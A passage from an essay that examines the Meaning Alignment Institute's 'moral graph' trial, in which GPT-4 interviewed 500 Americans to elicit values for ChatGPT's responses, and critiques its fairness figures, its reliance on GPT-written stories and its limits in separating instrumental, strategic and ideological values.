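In the trial, 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation, each chose one of three questions that someone might put to ChatGPT. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do his homework, and one from somebody who wanted to know what weapons the January 6 rioters had used. A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4 interviewed each participant about how ChatGPT should respond. If they answered with a slogan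 or a rule, it asked about choices they had made or someone they admired. It then summarized the participant's criteria on a "values card", which the participant could correct. The researchers report that 97% of participants ended up with a card.

Participants next read three stories, also written by GPT-4, in which a person moved from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. The researchers use "wiser" to mean that someone who has learned to choose by the new value no longer needs the old one in that context. The new value may clarify what was important about the old one or balance it against other concerns. Whenever a majority agreed that the person had become wiser, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new. They then ranked the values with PageRank, the method Google first used for web pages, which gives more weight to arrows from highly ranked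 values.

The result was a "moral graph" of 85 values and 100 arrows. Participants thought it wiser for the parent to spark the child's curiosity than to instil discipline, because curiosity would better give him the sense of achievement that discipline was meant to provide. They saw no such relation between sparking curiosity and making a healthy home, so the graph ranked neither above the other.

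Unlike the two-condition test, this approach doesn't require anyone to want everyone to hold a value. Klingefjord and colleagues say their definition of wisdom doesn't rely on an ultimate justification such as Kant's categorical imperative. The painter's ideal of grey seascapes wouldn't be ruled out, since it could apply only to her studio. The interview would rule out wealth if she agreed that it was only a means.

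### What the trial showed

The best-known result is that 89% of participants thought the process and its output were fair, in Edelman and colleagues' wording. The original paper describes the figure in three other ways. According to the abstract, 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value hadn't won. In the main text, participants saw their value next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% agreed that theirs was in a fair position. In an appendix, 89% of those whose value had lost to a wiser one endorsed the winner ahead of their own.

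A participant can think their value is in a fair place without preferring somebody else's or examining 85 values. The main text has the most detail on what participants saw, so the safest reading is that most people accepted the position of their own value relative to two others. In answer to a separate question, 89.1% said they felt well represented.

The trial did move people far from their first answers, as one published interview shows. A participant wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want and that an abortion would be murder. When the chatbot asked about her own life, she recalled a time at college when she thought she was pregnant. She had been frightened and would have had an abortion. The chatbot used this and her later answers about reading the Bible to produce a card called "Religious Adherence", which contained an instruction for ChatGPT to help users follow their religious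 beliefs.

She objected that helping a Muslim or a Buddhist follow their faith would violate hers, because she believed those faiths were false. The chatbot replied that the card concerned only her own dealings with ChatGPT, and she accepted the card, "but only with fellow Christians". The card describes a value that people of many faiths could want everyone to hold, but it isn't quite the one she held, so at least in this case, some of the agreement came from rewording.

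Klingefjord and colleagues asked people how well the values they submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about. They found no correlation between these ratings and how ideological people's first answers were, which counts against the suspicion that committed partisans felt tricked. But GPT-4's interview had shaped the cards describing people's values, and another prompted model had scored the first answers for ideology.

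The stories are an even weaker point. GPT-4 wrote each one to make the change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and the researchers acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. An obvious control would be to give half the participants a story in which a parent moves from curiosity to discipline. If most of them also approved of that change, the arrows would reflect GPT-4's storytelling more than wisdom.

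The worry is realistic. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that advice from ChatGPT affected whether people thought it right to sacrifice one life to save five, even when it came without an argument. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), participants rated how immoral eight acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Conversations with a chatbot changed their judgments, and the change remained about two weeks later. Kanwal and Tran argue more generally that measuring a preference helps to form it. People think better of a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, although both figures give the same information.

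An interview that changes someone's mind may have prompted reflection rather than distorted their views. One way to check would be to interview the same people again some months later, with a different model or a human interviewer, and see whether they still recognized their cards.

The method also has limits that better interviewing wouldn't remove. It can't resolve conflicts that are really about who has power over whom. An arrow requires only a majority, so if most participants had adapted to a caste norm, the graph might record obedience as the wiser value. The daughter-in-law could truthfully say that she attends to her elders' comfort and regards this as part of living well.

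OpenAI funded the trial, according to the first report on it, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*. The 2024 paper's three authors all belong to that institute. Nobody seems to have published an independent replication, or a trial in a country with a very different culture. In 2025, Edelman and colleagues, who include the same three authors, still listed as an open question whether such methods would work for larger and more diverse populations.

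### Instrumental, strategic and ideological considerations

Instrumental considerations are the easiest of the three to pick out. We can ask people whether they would still want something if it led to nothing else. This question works for wealth, and Moral Graph Elicitation includes a version of it in the interview. The answers are less definite when people want something both for itself and for its results, as many people want health. Asking whether everyone should want it doesn't help, because we would often like everyone to have a good means to an end.

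Strategic considerations are much harder to screen out, since a person who professes a value for advantage can give the same answers as a sincere person. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that people find it difficult to describe what they attend to unless they really choose that way. This may stop a careless liar, but they claim robustness only against well-meaning participants and leave malicious ones to later work. Changing people's incentives and observing what they do is more informative. An interview might not have revealed that the fruit pickers held back only where their colleagues could see them.

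For ideological considerations, it matters whether an idea signals group membership or supports somebody's power. Experiments can detect signalling by changing which party is said to back a policy. Someone whose support disappears when the label changes was probably responding to the label. In a 2003 study by the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen, students judged a welfare policy largely by which party they had been told supported it. Liberal students favoured even a harsh policy if Democrats backed it, and conservative students favoured even a generous one if Republicans did. Both groups denied that the party had influenced them.

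A norm can support an arrangement of power and still have the sincere agreement of the people it harms. No comparable experiment can detect such a norm, because these people would give the same answer whoever proposed it and would want everyone to follow it. The best evidence would come from giving them food, schooling and somewhere else to live, then asking them some years later whether they still agree with it.
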